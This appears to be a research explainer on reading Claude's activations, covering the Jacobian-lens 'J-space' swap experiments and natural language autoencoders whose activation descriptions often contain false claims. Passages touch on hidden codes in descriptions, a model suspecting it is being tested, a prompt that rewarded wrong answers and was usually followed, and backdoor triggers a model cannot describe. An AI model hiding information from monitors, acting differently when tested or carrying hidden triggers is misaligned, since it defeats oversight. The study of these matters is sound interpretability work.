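| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The first test partly measures something built into the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The second test is stronger evidence, because the model never states the intermediate concept. Swapping that concept also doesn't seem to work by directly inserting the new answer, since it took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did.

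The last row is harder to interpret because holding the J-space coordinates fixed keeps the original concept there while the remainder represents a different one. The result shows that the J-space part usually has more influence when the two conflict, but it doesn't show what the remainder could do if the J-space part were neutral.

### Why a small share of variance can decide the answer

Variance measures how much part of an activation changes, but that part's influence on the answer also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose a layer has two independent units, u with a standard deviation of 4 and w with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 16 and 1, so w accounts for about 6% of the total. If the next layer computes 10w and ignores u, everything after that depends only on w.

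Something similar seems to happen in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next layer's block responded up to about ten times as strongly to token directions as to random ones. Variance grows with the square of the response, so if the block amplified a part with 6% of the variance tenfold and left the rest unchanged, that part would account for about 86% of the variance in the block's output. This estimate is rough because the block is non-linear and the researchers tested each direction separately.

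### What the remainder does

The model also uses the remainder and can put much of that information into words when a task requires it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for the language, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Some information about the language must therefore have been available outside the swapped directions.

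Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue the text, Claude had to track how many characters were in a line. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65".

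A feature can thus be outside the J-space on one prompt and inside it on the next. The low scores for the remainder show that the model doesn't usually answer questions directly from it, but not that English has no words for its contents, which can be as simple as "This line is 46 characters long."

The effects of removing the J-space fit this pattern. The researchers deleted the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide band of layers, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

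Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the part of Claude used for deliberate reasoning is "built almost entirely out of words". The evidence doesn't establish this, because a lens with one direction per token can detect only words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-space may be only part of what the model reasons with.

### Single tokens as a vocabulary

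Many concepts have no single token, so the lens shows "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, as two separate entries that the reader has to connect. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those early layers lack such content or whether the lens fails to read it.

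Poor coverage may explain some of the failed swaps. In a set of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacing one concept with another gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for number words. The swap results alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

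A single idea can also appear as many words. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study, suspect in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the estimate of about 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens often describe facets of one thing. Tests with word lists support them. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at a time, and only one or two within a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them became detectable after the first few, including ones it hadn't read yet. The lens was apparently showing one category as dozens of separate words, much as a sparse autoencoder can split a feature into many entries.

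Changing the vocabulary can reveal different features. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026), who leads a team studying language models at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a working memory in language models compelling. He expects the lens to be a useful but limited tool for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. He and his students reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

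Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. On ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the lens often gave tokens meaning "what does it mean". Pushing activations away from the directions for these tokens made Qwen worse at working out the context. This preliminary result suggests a feature that the same method could easily miss in a model with no single token for the phrase.

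Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, mainly criticizes using the J-space to track consciousness, which is a separate question from whether it explains a model's answers. A newsletter article, *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, also reports his technical objections that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries of the relevant layers after seeing their results. They concede both points. The overlap with the logit lens makes the method less novel, but it doesn't undermine the swaps, which worked substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with either older lens.

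### Describing an activation in free text

Natural language autoencoders drop both the linear map and the fixed list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models, a verbalizer that describes an activation in prose and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer to be explained. Training works as follows:

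1. **Start from summaries.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses which features of each one a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. **Describe.** The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
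3. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs its estimate of the activation.
4. **Improve both.** Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from its starting point.

If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and h an activation scaled to length 1, the error that training reduces is

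L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The score is the fraction of variance explained. It was usually 0.3 to 0.4 with the summaries alone and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the J-space's 10%, because the studies used different models and the reconstructor isn't limited to adding up directions. They do suggest that text can preserve much of what a short list of tokens leaves out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible texts of 500 tokens, so the counting argument about finite descriptions matters little in practice here.

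But a text can help rebuild an activation without describing it. The reconstructor is a copy of the original model's early layers, so if a description quotes the passage the model was reading, the copy may recompute a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the passage, though they can't reproduce a long one in full. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well the text works as a prompt.

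### False details in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. In one example, the description correctly identified the theme as Korean historical records but wrongly said that the text mentioned the work *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This was typical of the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and other entities and 24% of claims about finer details.

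Training made the reconstructions more accurate, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time to see which ones affected the reconstruction. Deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting false ones, and false claims related to the topic had more effect than unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes.

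They also checked for a hidden code, such as information carried by the order of the points or the exact wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. This makes a code in the wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one in the content. If a description falsely says that the text mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a paraphrase or translation repeats the false claim, which still indicates to the reconstructor that the topic is Korean history.

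Some of the claims in the descriptions are about the model itself, such as that it suspects it is being tested. These are harder to check than claims about the text, because researchers have no text to compare them with. The verbalizer could also add information that the activation doesn't contain, as a flexible probe can.

### A version trained on false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers used Anthropic's published code and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to test how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used to start training. They started one version from ordinary summaries and another from statements that they had told Claude to make related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

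After training, the researchers collected descriptions for 1,000 new text snippets, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the descriptions' claims were true of the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
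| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false summaries came to reconstruct almost as well as the ordinary version, even though more than 99% of its claims were still false. In the ordinary version, reconstruction improved while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 had a much higher share of true claims than either, but its reconstruction score was only 0.61.

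Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, every starting summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence within the first 12% of steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. False statements that vary with the activation can help reconstruction, so training won't necessarily remove them.

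The false summaries still carried some information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to make everything else up, and that may have helped a great deal. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The experiments used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own run on Qwen, so the numbers could differ for larger models.

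The training objective can score false descriptions as highly as true ones. Let s be any reversible way of rewriting text, such as exchanging "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer writes s(V(h)) instead of V(h), and the reconstructor first undoes the exchange, its output is R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)). The reconstruction and its score are unchanged, but texts about dogs are now described as being about cats. Only the starting summaries, the penalty for straying from them and the models' earlier training on English favour the ordinary meanings. In some early runs without the starting summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got garbled text even as the reconstruction scores rose.

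A description can therefore carry information that its words don't express, much as a score of 0.62 for "red bill" encoded the species of a tern. The fraction of variance explained measures how much information the description carries, but showing that its words are true requires separate evidence.

### Testing what the words mean

One test is to edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match the new words. If the verbalizer were using "dog" to mean "cat", the edit would have the wrong effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, the model ended the couplet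 with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, instead of "rabbit".

That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They edited the description to say even numbers were penalised, and the resulting change to the activation made odd answers more common. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt.

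Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Although many of their details were wrong, the descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. The researchers then found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

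A missing description is weaker evidence, because some information may be hard for a model to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and may be unable to describe it, even when other methods can detect it. That would be a limit on the model's ability to describe its own state, since the people who planted the trigger could still describe it in plain English.
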